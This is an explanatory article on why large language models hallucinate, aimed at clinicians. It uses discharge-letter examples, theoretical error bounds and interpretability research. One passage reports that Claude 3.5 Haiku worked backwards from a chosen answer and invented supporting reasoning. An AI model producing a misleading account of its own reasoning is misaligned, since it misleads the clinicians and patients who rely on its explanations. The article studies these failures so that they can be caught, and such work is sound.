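# Hallucination in large language models: why false answers sound confident, what sampling temperature does, and why clinicians accept them

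## What counts as a hallucination and how a language model writes an answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Such programs run chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and clinicians use them to summarise notes, draft letters and look up medical questions. Their output is nearly always fluent and often right, but some of it is plausible falsehoods stated as fact, which researchers call hallucinations. A hallucination about a drug or a diagnosis can reach a patient if the clinician believes it.

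*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example from outside medicine. Adam Tauman Kalai is a computer scientist at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In May 2025, he and his colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from 2002. DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Llama, a model from Meta, answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. All three titles and years were wrong (he finished in 2001). None of the models had searched the web.

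A single model can also give different false answers to the same question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web page that accompanies the paper, describes a chatbot that gave three different titles for the same dissertation, all of them wrong. DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai's birthday as 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts, even though the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. All three dates were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

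Newer models did the same with an abbreviation. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek "What does PGGB stand for?" (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). The answers, in that order, were "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three are wrong, and Claude's doesn't fit the letters. None of the replies was "I don't know" or a question about where the abbreviation came from. These answers should worry a clinician because they look ordinary. The dissertation titles also sound like titles of machine learning dissertations, and nothing in their wording would make a reader suspicious unless they already knew the right one.

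### How the text comes about

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. A model may receive the name DEEPSEEK, for example, as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, and this split can make it hard to count letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds the name contains, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although there is only one. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the name letter by letter and counted correctly.

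At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The program then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Suppose a draft letter has reached the words "The patient is allergic to". The model might give "penicillin" a probability of 0.55 and "latex" 0.10, with the rest spread thinly over thousands of other tokens (the numbers are invented). A draw would then yield penicillin a little more than half the time and latex one time in ten. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens these probabilities before the draw. The probability of a whole text of $n$ tokens is the product of the steps:

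$$p(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n) = p(w_1)\; p(w_2 \mid w_1) \cdots p(w_n \mid w_1 \ldots w_{n-1})$$

This calculation does not look up the patient's allergies. If the medical record is in the model's input, the record only changes the probabilities, though usually by enough to make the recorded allergy by far the most likely continuation.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model adjusts its internal numbers to predict the next token in a very large body of text as well as it can. OpenAI's web page notes that this text carries no labels for true and false, so the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from. In such text, a date almost always follows the words "was born on", and a model learns that easily. Learning which date belongs to which person is harder. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system trained on flawless text should spell correctly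 but may still make up a birthday that the text never mentioned. The training text also ends at a certain date, the knowledge cutoff, and the model has no information about later events unless someone supplies it. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, explains that the model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts.

A model that repeatedly predicts the next token is already a crude chatbot, as Horokh and Rizzo (2026) explain in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by showing it examples of good replies, collecting people's ratings of its answers and rewarding the kinds of reply they want. One aim is to reduce hallucination, for instance by getting the model to express uncertainty. Post-training helps, but the chatbots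 that invented the dissertation titles had all been through it.

Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to the fitting of a model to a body of text, not to the word-by-word procedure itself. Their mathematical argument applies whatever order the model writes in, and they note that people also speak one word at a time.

### What the word covers

For clinical use, a hallucination is best defined as a plausible statement, presented as fact, that is false or that the material given to the model does not support. This definition excludes gibberish, which current models rarely produce, and claims honestly marked as uncertain. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, warn evaluators not to treat "X is likely true" as the same claim as "X is true", and the difference is important in a radiology report.

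The clause about support has an older origin. Liu and colleagues trace the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers studying automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. Once people began asking chatbots questions without giving them a document, the term also came to cover false statements about the world. OpenAI's definition, "plausible but false statements", includes only this newer sense, which is too narrow for a hospital. If a model adds to a discharge letter that the patient stopped smoking ten years ago, and nobody ever recorded her smoking history, the statement doesn't belong in the letter, even if it happens to be true.

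A fictional case can help sort the types of error. A 71-year-old woman is in hospital with pneumonia. Her notes record an allergy to penicillin, a course of the antibiotic clarithromycin, and long-term treatment with warfarin, a drug that slows clotting. Her INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots, is 4.5, and her target is 2 to 3. A language model drafts her discharge letter from these notes.

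| Kind of error | In the draft letter | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic hallucination | "No known drug allergies." | The notes record an allergy to penicillin. |
| Extrinsic hallucination | "Clarithromycin does not affect warfarin." | Clarithromycin strengthens the effect of warfarin. The notes do not mention the interaction either way. |
| Omission | The list of medicines leaves out warfarin. | No sentence is false, but her family doctor lacks a fact that matters. |
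| Outdated fact | "Total course seven days, as in the hospital guideline." | The hospital has since cut the course to five days. |
| Faulty reasoning | "INR 4.5, target 2 to 3, so increase the warfarin." | Both numbers are right and the conclusion is backwards. |

The best reason to distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations is that readers have to check for them differently. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the text the model was working from, such as clinical notes, so anyone with that text and enough time can find it by comparison. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts facts outside that text, so the reader needs a drug reference, a guideline or prior knowledge to find it.

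The literature does not use these terms consistently. In the older usage that Liu and colleagues describe, an extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source cannot confirm, even if it is true, so the smoking history would count as one. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests developed largely at Meta, compares the statement with the model's training data instead. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model with a knowledge cutoff of September 2023 that names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, after the 2024 Paris games have taken place. They do not call this wrong answer a hallucination, because the training data supported it.

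They separate hallucinations from outdated answers because the remedies differ. A model that abstains when unsure will hallucinate less, but correcting its outdated answers requires newer material. The distinction is reasonable for someone building a model, but a clinician cannot inspect the training data, and a patient on a superseded dose is no better off because the dose was once correct. For clinical purposes, it is better to judge answers against current facts. Outdated facts still deserve a separate label, mainly because pasting a current guideline into the prompt may correct them.

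Sometimes the supplied text is wrong. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" and, when asked for his address, replies that he is fictional and has none. Researchers who study summarization would call that reply a hallucination, but those who study general knowledge would not. The same disagreement can arise over clinical notes. Suppose an arthritis patient's notes list her methotrexate dose as 10 mg daily, a dangerous error because it should be 10 mg weekly. If the model's summary gives the dose as weekly, it contradicts the notes but is medically correct.

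To settle such cases, Liu and colleagues ask every evaluator to specify a reference world (what counts as true), a view (which part of it the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). Each claim in an answer is then labeled true, false or unknown, and the answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. The scheme's main merit is that it requires people to write down what they usually leave implicit. In clinical use, however, the unrecorded smoking history could go uncounted, because a claim that nobody can evaluate is labeled unknown. Choosing between two sources is also not always enough. With the methotrexate, a pharmacist would want the model to raise a visible query instead of silently copying or correcting the source.

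Some critics object to the word "hallucination" because in medicine it means a perception without an external stimulus, such as seeing a person in an empty chair (an example from *Visual Hallucinations in Serotonergic Psychedelics and Lewy Body Diseases*), and a language model perceives nothing. Some authors prefer "confabulation", the neurological term for filling gaps in memory with invented detail. But *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* describes a narrower use of that word, for answers that are wrong and also change arbitrarily from one run to the next.

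### Why the definition changes the numbers

Medical studies define hallucination differently. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, define medical hallucination as any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content, and their classification includes incomplete chains of reasoning. The advice to increase the warfarin would count under this definition but not in *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry*, which sorts errors into six categories and separates fabrication from omission, misinterpretation and faulty reasoning. *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses*, which compares chatbots' answers about sedation, uses the word "confabulation" and grades even an incomplete statement as a mild case. The letter about the woman with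 pneumonia therefore contains four or five hallucinations under the broadest of these definitions and perhaps two or three under the psychiatric one.

Two tests of GPT-5 gave very different results. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked models to classify 200 made-up names of bacterial species. It counted assigning a property to one of these names as a hallucination, and the prompt explicitly allowed the reply "NA". GPT-5 recognised 97.5% of the names as unknown, so its hallucination rate was at most 2.5%. Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with real answers. It answered 49% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, was 0.05, so it must have answered about 44% of the questions incorrectly.

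One could quote either 2.5% or 44% as "the hallucination rate of GPT-5". The two studies behind these figures counted different failures, and a low rate of one does not imply a low rate of the other. For example, a model may be good at rejecting a bacterium that nobody has described but poor at remembering who held an obscure office. The studies also used different questions and prompts, so the difference in definition does not explain the whole gap.

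The same set of answers can give two error rates, depending on whether the questions a model declined are counted. OpenAI reports that a smaller model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52% of the SimpleQA questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Its error rate is therefore 26% of all questions, or 54% of the questions it answered. An older model, o4-mini, almost never declined and was wrong on 75% of all questions, or about 76% of those it answered. The older model's error rate is almost three times the newer model's across all questions, but only about 1.4 times across answered questions. Both rates are valid, but the second is the relevant one for a clinician who already has an answer on the screen, because it excludes the questions the model declined.

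Differing definitions of hallucination have made it harder to combine the evidence. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not pool their results, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently and partly because they differed in design, model and setting. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), setting one benchmark's results beside another's "partly compares definitions rather than methods". A vendor's claim that a product cuts hallucinations by 40% can't be interpreted until the vendor explains which errors it counted, what it compared them with and what it divided by.

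The person holding the draft letter has to decide whether this text, as it stands, may be used in the patient's care. This is narrower than the question in any of these studies because it concerns one output and one patient. It still covers every row of the table, since a missing anticoagulant can do as much harm as an invented fact.

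## Finding out why a false answer arose

The pharmacist who reads the discharge letter for the woman with pneumonia crosses out "Clarithromycin does not affect warfarin". This letter is now safer, but the next one may contain the same sentence. The remedy depends on why the model wrote it. Pasting a drug reference into the prompt helps if the model lacked the fact, but does little if the model misreads the reference. A clinician can often narrow down the cause by examining the prompt and the answer and asking again, even without access to the training text or the model's internal calculations.

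### Facts that the training text rarely states

Details that follow no rule, such as dates, titles and reference numbers, are the first things to suspect. A gap in the training text is likely if the model gets famous examples right, gets an obscure one wrong and changes its answer between attempts, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. The warfarin sentence doesn't fit this pattern, because many texts describe the interaction.

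Kalai and colleagues explain why such gaps lead to false answers even when every sentence in the training text is true. They published the argument as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature*, with the same bounds, in April 2026. They start from the premise that writing a valid answer is at least as hard as recognising one, so a model that cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones will not reliably write the right ones.

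Let $c$ be a prompt, such as "When was Mia Holdner born?" (an invented person), and let $r$ be a plausible reply.

- $V_c$ is the set of valid replies to $c$, here the right date and "I don't know". $E_c$ is the set of wrong replies, here the other 364 dates. $|V_c|$ and $|E_c|$ are the sizes of these sets.
- $\mu(c)$ is the probability that prompt $c$ comes up.
- $p(r \mid c)$ is the probability of reply $r$ in the training text, and $\hat p(r \mid c)$ is the probability that the pretrained model gives it. The training text has no errors, so $p$ is zero for every reply in $E_c$.
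- $\text{err}$ is the model's error rate, the probability that its reply is in $E_c$ when the prompt comes from $\mu$ and the reply from $\hat p$.

Now imagine a quiz. Half of its items are prompts with their replies from the training text, and the other half are prompts with a wrong reply picked at random. The task is to label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can serve as the quiz-taker: label an item valid if $\hat p(r \mid c)$ is above $1/K$, and invalid otherwise. Here $K = \min_c |E_c|$ is the smallest number of wrong replies that any prompt has, which is 364 for birthdays. The share of items that this rule mislabels is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The bound is

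$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \delta .$$

The fraction is small when wrong replies greatly outnumber valid ones (2/364, or about 0.5%, for birthdays). The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. Let $T$ be the set of items that the rule labels valid. Then $\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$, the difference between the share of the model's output that lies in $T$ and the share of the training text that does.

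The factor of two comes from comparing the quiz with the model's own writing. If the rule labels a wrong reply valid, the model must have given that reply a probability above $1/K$, so the reply adds more than $\mu(c)/K$ to the error rate. In the quiz, at least $K$ wrong replies share half of the items for that prompt equally, so this one adds at most $\mu(c)/2K$ to the mislabelled share. The rule can also wrongly reject a valid reply because the model gave it too little probability. If the model is calibrated, a matching amount of its output must also lie below the threshold, and nearly all of that output is wrong replies. The two subtracted terms cover the exceptions.

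Two extreme models show how the bound behaves. The first has no information about birthdays and gives each of the 365 dates equal probability. It rejects every date, including the right one, so it mislabels half the quiz. If its training text contains no abstentions, $\delta$ is zero and the bound is about 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%. The second model always writes "I don't know", although abstentions make up only 10% of its training text. It avoids every error by being badly calibrated. All of its output lies in $T$, compared with 10% of the training text, so $\delta$ is 0.9 and the bound falls below zero.

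Pretraining works against that escape. It minimises cross-entropy, the average of $-\log \hat p$ over the training text. Suppose we multiply all the probabilities above the threshold by a factor $s$ and rescale the total to one. At $s = 1$, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to $s$ has absolute value $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, some other value of $s$ fits the text better, and training should move a flexible enough model towards it. Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem either, since the bound already allows for them.

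### Why facts seen once matter

To turn the bound into a prediction, Kalai and colleagues consider facts with no pattern at all. The right answer to each prompt is a random draw from the possible replies, independent of every other answer. The training text has $N$ examples, each a prompt with a reply. Let $S$ be the set of prompts that the text answers exactly once, ignoring any "I don't know", and let $\text{sr} = |S|/N$ be the singleton rate. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which

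$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} \;-\; \delta .$$

The singleton rate matters because, in a random sample, the share of items that occur once is a good estimate of the probability that the next item will be new, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a million birthday statements cover 800 celebrities a thousand times each and 200,000 other people once each. The singleton rate is 20%, so about one new question in five should concern someone whose birthday the text never states.

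Training cannot have made the model favour the right date for such a person. Kalai and colleagues use this fact in their proof, in the *Nature* supplement. Since the trained model does not depend on the missing answers, we can treat those answers as if they were drawn after training. The quiz-taker then mislabels, on average, half of the items about these people, whatever rule it uses. If these people account for 20% of questions, the misclassification rate is at least about 10%, and doubling it gives 20%.

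The theorem predicts errors about facts that never appear in the text. Facts mentioned once only help to estimate how many facts are missing, and a model could memorise all of those mentioned once and the theorem would still hold.

The correction terms can be large. The table uses a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong answers per question. Its last column is based on a second result in the same theorem, an upper bound for a calibrated model that memorises every answer in the training text, guesses evenly among the possible answers to the other questions, and abstains as often as the text does.

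| Training examples, $N$ | $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt N$ | Lower bound on errors, before subtracting $\delta$ | Upper bound for the memorising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | none (the result is negative) | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% | 20.1% |

The constants are the same in the preprint and in *Nature*. The 35 comes from requiring 99% certainty, which gives a term of $6\ln 300$ (about 34.2), rounded up in the proof. Any miscalibration lowers the bound further. With $\delta = 0.1$, the 18% in the last row falls to 8%.

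Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. This summary omits the corrections and is imprecise about what the 20% measures. The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of people, and in the example above more than 99% of the people appear only once. The predicted error rate is an average that weights questions by how often they appear in the training text, so a user who asks mostly about obscure people should expect a higher error rate.

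Medicine also fits the assumptions only in part. A drug interaction often follows from the enzymes that clear the two drugs, so it is not random, and a model may learn such regularities. A clinic's telephone number or the date of a small trial is much closer to the theorem's arbitrary facts. The bound applies to pretrained models, whereas clinicians use models that have been through post-training. It explains why pretrained models make errors, but it doesn't give an error rate for a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

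The singleton rate does not easily explain invented references. Authors publicise their papers, so titles tend to appear many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. Few titles should appear only once, yet chatbots are notorious for making up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

### Familiar names with unfamiliar details

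Research on a model's internal activity suggests another reason why models invent references. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, traced features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that accompanies a recognisable idea, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name. The researchers asked the model which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name that belongs to no one famous. The model wrote that he plays pickleball when it was merely continuing the text, but when it replied as an assistant, it apologised and wrote that it had no record of him.

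They then traced which features had raised or lowered the probability of the apology. Features for sports made naming a sport more likely, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. This group was active by default whenever the model replied as an assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened it. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people suppressed this group, and the model answered "Basketball".

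The researchers tested this account by altering the features. Switching on the "known answer" features during the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening the same features during the Jordan question sometimes made the model produce words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of an answer.

The researchers also traced a false reference that the model gave without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the familiar-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the features that would have led to an apology. When the researchers strongly inhibited the familiar-name features, the model declined to answer. It had declined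 without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. The Karpathy error therefore arose because the name was familiar, although the model could not supply a correct title.

An earlier paper, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), provides similar evidence. It describes internal directions that separate names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. Changing these directions made a model refuse questions about familiar entities and invent attributes for unfamiliar ones. The researchers found the directions in a pretrained model, and the same directions also altered refusals in the chat version, which suggests that post-training made use of a distinction already present in the model.

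This is good causal evidence for a handful of prompts, but much weaker support for a general theory of hallucination. The Anthropic team published cases in which its method worked and said that there were many in which it did not. Its interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and one of them, switching on the "unknown name" features, was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. The team concluded that it had found only part of the mechanism.

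The Karpathy case suggests that clinicians can treat a well-known drug, disease or author combined with a detail that few texts mention as a warning sign. Extending the finding from researchers' names to drugs is a guess, but acting on it takes little effort. For example, a claim about a rare warfarin interaction deserves more suspicion than warfarin's familiarity would suggest.

### Tasks that the model represents badly

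Some errors can't be explained by gaps in the training text. In Kalai and colleagues' letter-counting test, Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, with some answers as high as 6 and 7, even though the spelling was in the prompt. The likely cause is that the word is split into tokens rather than individual letters.

The general principle is easier to see in an older kind of language model, the trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. Give it "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", with "her mind" and "his mind" as the possible endings. In both cases it sees only "out of", so it must treat the two sentences alike and be wrong at least half the time. For questions with exactly one right answer and no option to abstain, the bound is

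$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}(\mathcal G).$$

$C$ is the smallest number of choices for any question. $\mathcal G$ is the family of rules for classifying answers as valid or invalid by setting a threshold on the probabilities from a given type of model, and $\text{opt}(\mathcal G)$ is the lowest misclassification rate of any rule in $\mathcal G$. For the trigram model, $C$ is 2 and $\text{opt}(\mathcal G)$ is 1/2, so the error rate is at least 1/2 regardless of the amount of training text.

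The sign of a badly represented task is that the model fails on ordinary examples but succeeds when it works through the steps, as DeepSeek-R1 did by spelling out the name. Counting the doses on a hospital chart would be a sensible task to test this way, although ordinary software should do the counting whatever the result. If the error disappears when the model lists every dose before counting, more medical text would not have helped.

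An unusual question can produce a similar failure. Kalai and colleagues give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be rare enough in training text that some models get it wrong. One can test for this by putting the same question in a more common form and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Errors in the training text

A model can also give a false answer because its training text contained the error. The theorems above assume flawless training text, but real training text contains many factual errors. Kalai and colleagues cite three studies in which models repeated such errors, and they expect these errors to make real error rates higher than their bounds. Post-training removes some of the copied errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

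The pattern for a copied error is almost the opposite of the one for rare facts. The false answer stays the same across fresh conversations, and a search finds the same claim in print. If the model keeps writing the false claim that clarithromycin does not affect warfarin, a copied error becomes more plausible. Software that always picks the most probable token will also repeat a bad guess, however, so finding the claim in print is better evidence of copying than repetition is. Agreement between the model and a website is weak evidence that either is right, because the model may have learned the claim from that website or from others like it.

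### False premises and missing documents

A false answer can come from the prompt, so it helps to reread the prompt before blaming the model's training. Suppose a junior doctor asks about a woman with pneumonia who has never taken metformin, "How long should she stay on the metformin that cardiology started?" A reply of "three months, then review" is false, but the doctor introduced the error by presenting the metformin as a fact. To test for this, one can ask a question without the premise, such as "According to these notes, which drugs is she taking?" If the new answer doesn't mention metformin, the wording of the first question caused the error.

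Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, cite large evaluations in which even leading models did not reliably abstain when a question had a false premise or lacked necessary context. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solved the problem. Their own experiments are more relevant to a model that works from supplied documents. They took 1,000 questions from each of three collections: open questions with no definite answer, questions paired with passages that may not contain the answer, and questions that require several documents, one of which has sometimes been removed.

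For each question they compared two scores that the model computes before it writes anything:

$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x).$$

Here $x$ is the input and $z$ is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The token $c^*$ is the highest-scoring one that would begin an answer, and $a^*$ is the highest-scoring one that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive $\Delta$ means the model leans towards answering. One small model had a $\Delta$ of 3.25 on a question with no answer, which makes the best answering token about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining one ($e^{3.25} \approx 26$). The sign of $\Delta$ matched whether the models actually answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

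Across ten open models, an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions had a $\Delta$ of zero or more, ranging from 11% for the best model, Qwen 9B, to 41% for the worst, Gemma 4B. The models always took the most probable token, so random drawing cannot explain these answers. When one answerable and one unanswerable question were picked at random, $\Delta$ was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time. The models therefore contained information about which questions were answerable, but it was often too weak to stop an answer.

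Nguyen and colleagues traced the imbalance to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the model. Those that favour answering act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and often don't correct enough. Multiplying the output of the answering components by ten nearly eliminated needless abstention, but multiplying that of the abstaining components by a thousand hardly reduced false answers. This differs from the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which refusal is the default and familiarity switches it off. Both accounts may be right, since the models and methods differ.

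The ten models have 3 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and are much smaller than the leading commercial systems, so the 27% can't be assumed to hold for a hospital's chatbot. When given a document to answer from, a model may answer even if the document doesn't contain the answer. Asking it to quote the supporting sentence, and then looking for that sentence in the document, exposes many such cases.

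The same check helps when the document does contain the answer but the model misreads it, as with "No known drug allergies" in the discharge letter. Adding more documents is unlikely to correct this kind of error. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that search may not help with errors such as the miscounted letters. When a search finds nothing useful, tests that give no credit for "I don't know" still reward guessing.

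### An early mistake that later text defends

A model continues from the text it has already written, so a false statement makes later mistakes that support it more likely. Researchers call this snowballing. In the discharge letter, after advising an increase in warfarin, the model might add that the patient's blood is clotting too quickly, when her INR of 4.5 means it is clotting too slowly. The model wrote this explanation as a continuation of the advice, so it is not independent support for the advice, even though it looks like it.

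Kalai and colleagues mention snowballing among the causes that others have proposed, but give no bound for it. In a related example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model had a target answer before it wrote out its reasoning. The researchers traced how it worked backwards from that answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it. A model's written explanation can therefore be derived from the answer it is meant to justify.

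Snowballing is likely if a chain of false statements all support the earliest one. One way to test for it is to ask about the first claim alone in a new conversation: "A patient on warfarin has an INR of 4.5 and a target of 2 to 3. Should the dose go up or down?" If the model now answers correctly, it had access to the relevant knowledge, and something in the earlier conversation caused the error. One correct reply could be luck, so it's best to repeat the question a few times. Asking "Are you sure?" in the original conversation is a poorer test, because the false text is still part of the input.

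### Whether hallucination can be eliminated

Some researchers argue that such investigation has a limit, because no language model can ever be free of hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) offer a proof of this in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat a model as a computable function, meaning a procedure that a computer can carry out and that always finishes. They assume that each question has exactly one correct output, and they count any other output as a hallucination.

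The proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor introduced to compare infinite sets. We can list all the models, at every stage of their training, as $\hat h_0, \hat h_1, \hat h_2, \ldots$ and all possible questions as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$. We then define the true answers $f$ to differ from model 0's answer on question 0, model 1's answer on question 1, and so on, so that $f(s_i) \ne \hat h_i(s_i)$ for every $i$. For example, if model 0 answers question 0 with "yes", the true answer is "no". Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. If we instead make the true answer to question $i$ differ from the answers of all the models 0 to $i$, each model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

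The proof is valid, but it shows less than the title suggests. For any list of models, it constructs a set of truths that contradicts their outputs, so that they all fail on it. Real facts, such as the side effects of warfarin, don't depend on what a model writes. The definition of hallucination is also strict, because if the one correct output is "no", then "I don't know" counts as a hallucination just as "yes" does. Xu and colleagues extend their argument to problems that need more computation than a model can perform, where the limit is less contrived. Kalai and colleagues accept this limit and give the example of code-breaking, where a model that cannot decrypt a message can avoid error only by admitting that it can't.

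*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the diagonal argument and concludes that hallucination-free models are mathematically impossible. It adds that a second model used as a checker has the same limitation. The paper argues that a model faced with a question it cannot answer must either refuse, which reveals its incompleteness, or attempt an answer, which leads to hallucination. For a clinician, hallucination is much worse, because a false answer may reach the patient, whereas after a refusal the doctor can ask a pharmacist.

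Another objection is that the errors could be very rare. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) grants that errors remain on infinitely many inputs, but argues that their probability matters more than their number. For example, a model might fail on every question longer than a million words, which is an infinite set, without any user noticing. The paper proves that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of hallucination negligible, but it does not show that anyone could assemble that combination in practice.

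*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) also finds the definitions of Xu and colleagues too restrictive, but it reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. Models must generalise from past text to a world that keeps producing new cases, and nothing guarantees correct answers on cases unlike the training data. This is closer to the problem hospitals face, because a new drug or an unusual patient may have no precedent in the text. The argument does not show, though, that a system must answer in such cases instead of declining.

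In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue the opposite under a heading that calls hallucinations "inevitable only for base models", meaning pretrained ones. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it writes "I don't know" in response to anything it cannot look up or calculate. The program never hallucinates, which is consistent with their bound because it matches the distribution of ordinary text very poorly, so $\delta$ is large. In the *Nature* version, they omit the heading and the example but still say that post-trained models should not hallucinate and should therefore be poorly calibrated in this sense.

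The program's weakness is that it answers very little. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, shows that for some subjects this weakness cannot be avoided entirely. He allows a system to answer "yes", "no" or "abstain" and counts only wrong definite answers as hallucinations. In a formal theory rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem, such as standard arithmetic, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof and some have neither. No computer program can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one, even if any reply to the rest is allowed. A program that never hallucinates must therefore abstain on some statements that can be proved or disproved.

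That result concerns the worst case in an infinite domain, and Imamura says that it does not estimate how often real systems hallucinate. It places no such limit on a finite table of drug interactions, which a program can look up. A system could therefore, in principle, never give a false answer about a fixed list of drugs, provided that it abstains on everything else. Abstaining at the right moments is harder. The database program abstains whenever an entry is missing, but a language model has no such list to consult. In the Karpathy case, a familiar name was enough to make Claude 3.5 Haiku answer instead of abstaining.

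## Why false answers sound sure, and how to test a model's certainty

A model that abstained whenever it was likely to be wrong would be much safer on a ward, even if it answered few questions. Building or testing such a model requires a measure of its certainty. People use "confidence" for three different measures, which can disagree.

### Token probability, stated confidence and tone

Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot, "Does clarithromycin affect warfarin?" The model assigns probabilities of 0.55 to "No" and 0.45 to "Yes" as the first token of its reply (the numbers are invented). The program draws "No", and the model continues, "Clarithromycin has no significant effect on warfarin." When the pharmacist asks how sure it is, it writes "95%". The probability of "No" was only slightly above even, but the answer shows no doubt and the stated confidence is close to certainty.

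Token probability measures how likely particular wording is to come next, and truth is only one influence on that. *Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three replies that all name Brasilia as the capital of Brazil in different words. A model could put nearly all its probability on the right city and still give each sentence a modest probability, because the total is divided among the three.

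Averaging token probabilities over a whole sentence can also hide uncertainty about one token. Once the reply begins with "No", the following words have to fit it, so each may have a probability close to one. The average is then high even though the first token was almost a toss-up. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) describes a finance question whose right answer was 15 December 2022, and the false reply differed only in the year, 2021. On a drug chart, the one token that matters might be a dose or the word "weekly".

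A model writes its stated confidence, such as "95%", token by token like any other text, and no step copies the 0.55 into the sentence. The stated number may still be useful. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which asking models about their own answers gave some indication of whether the answers were right. That indication is better for some models and questions than for others, so it needs testing.

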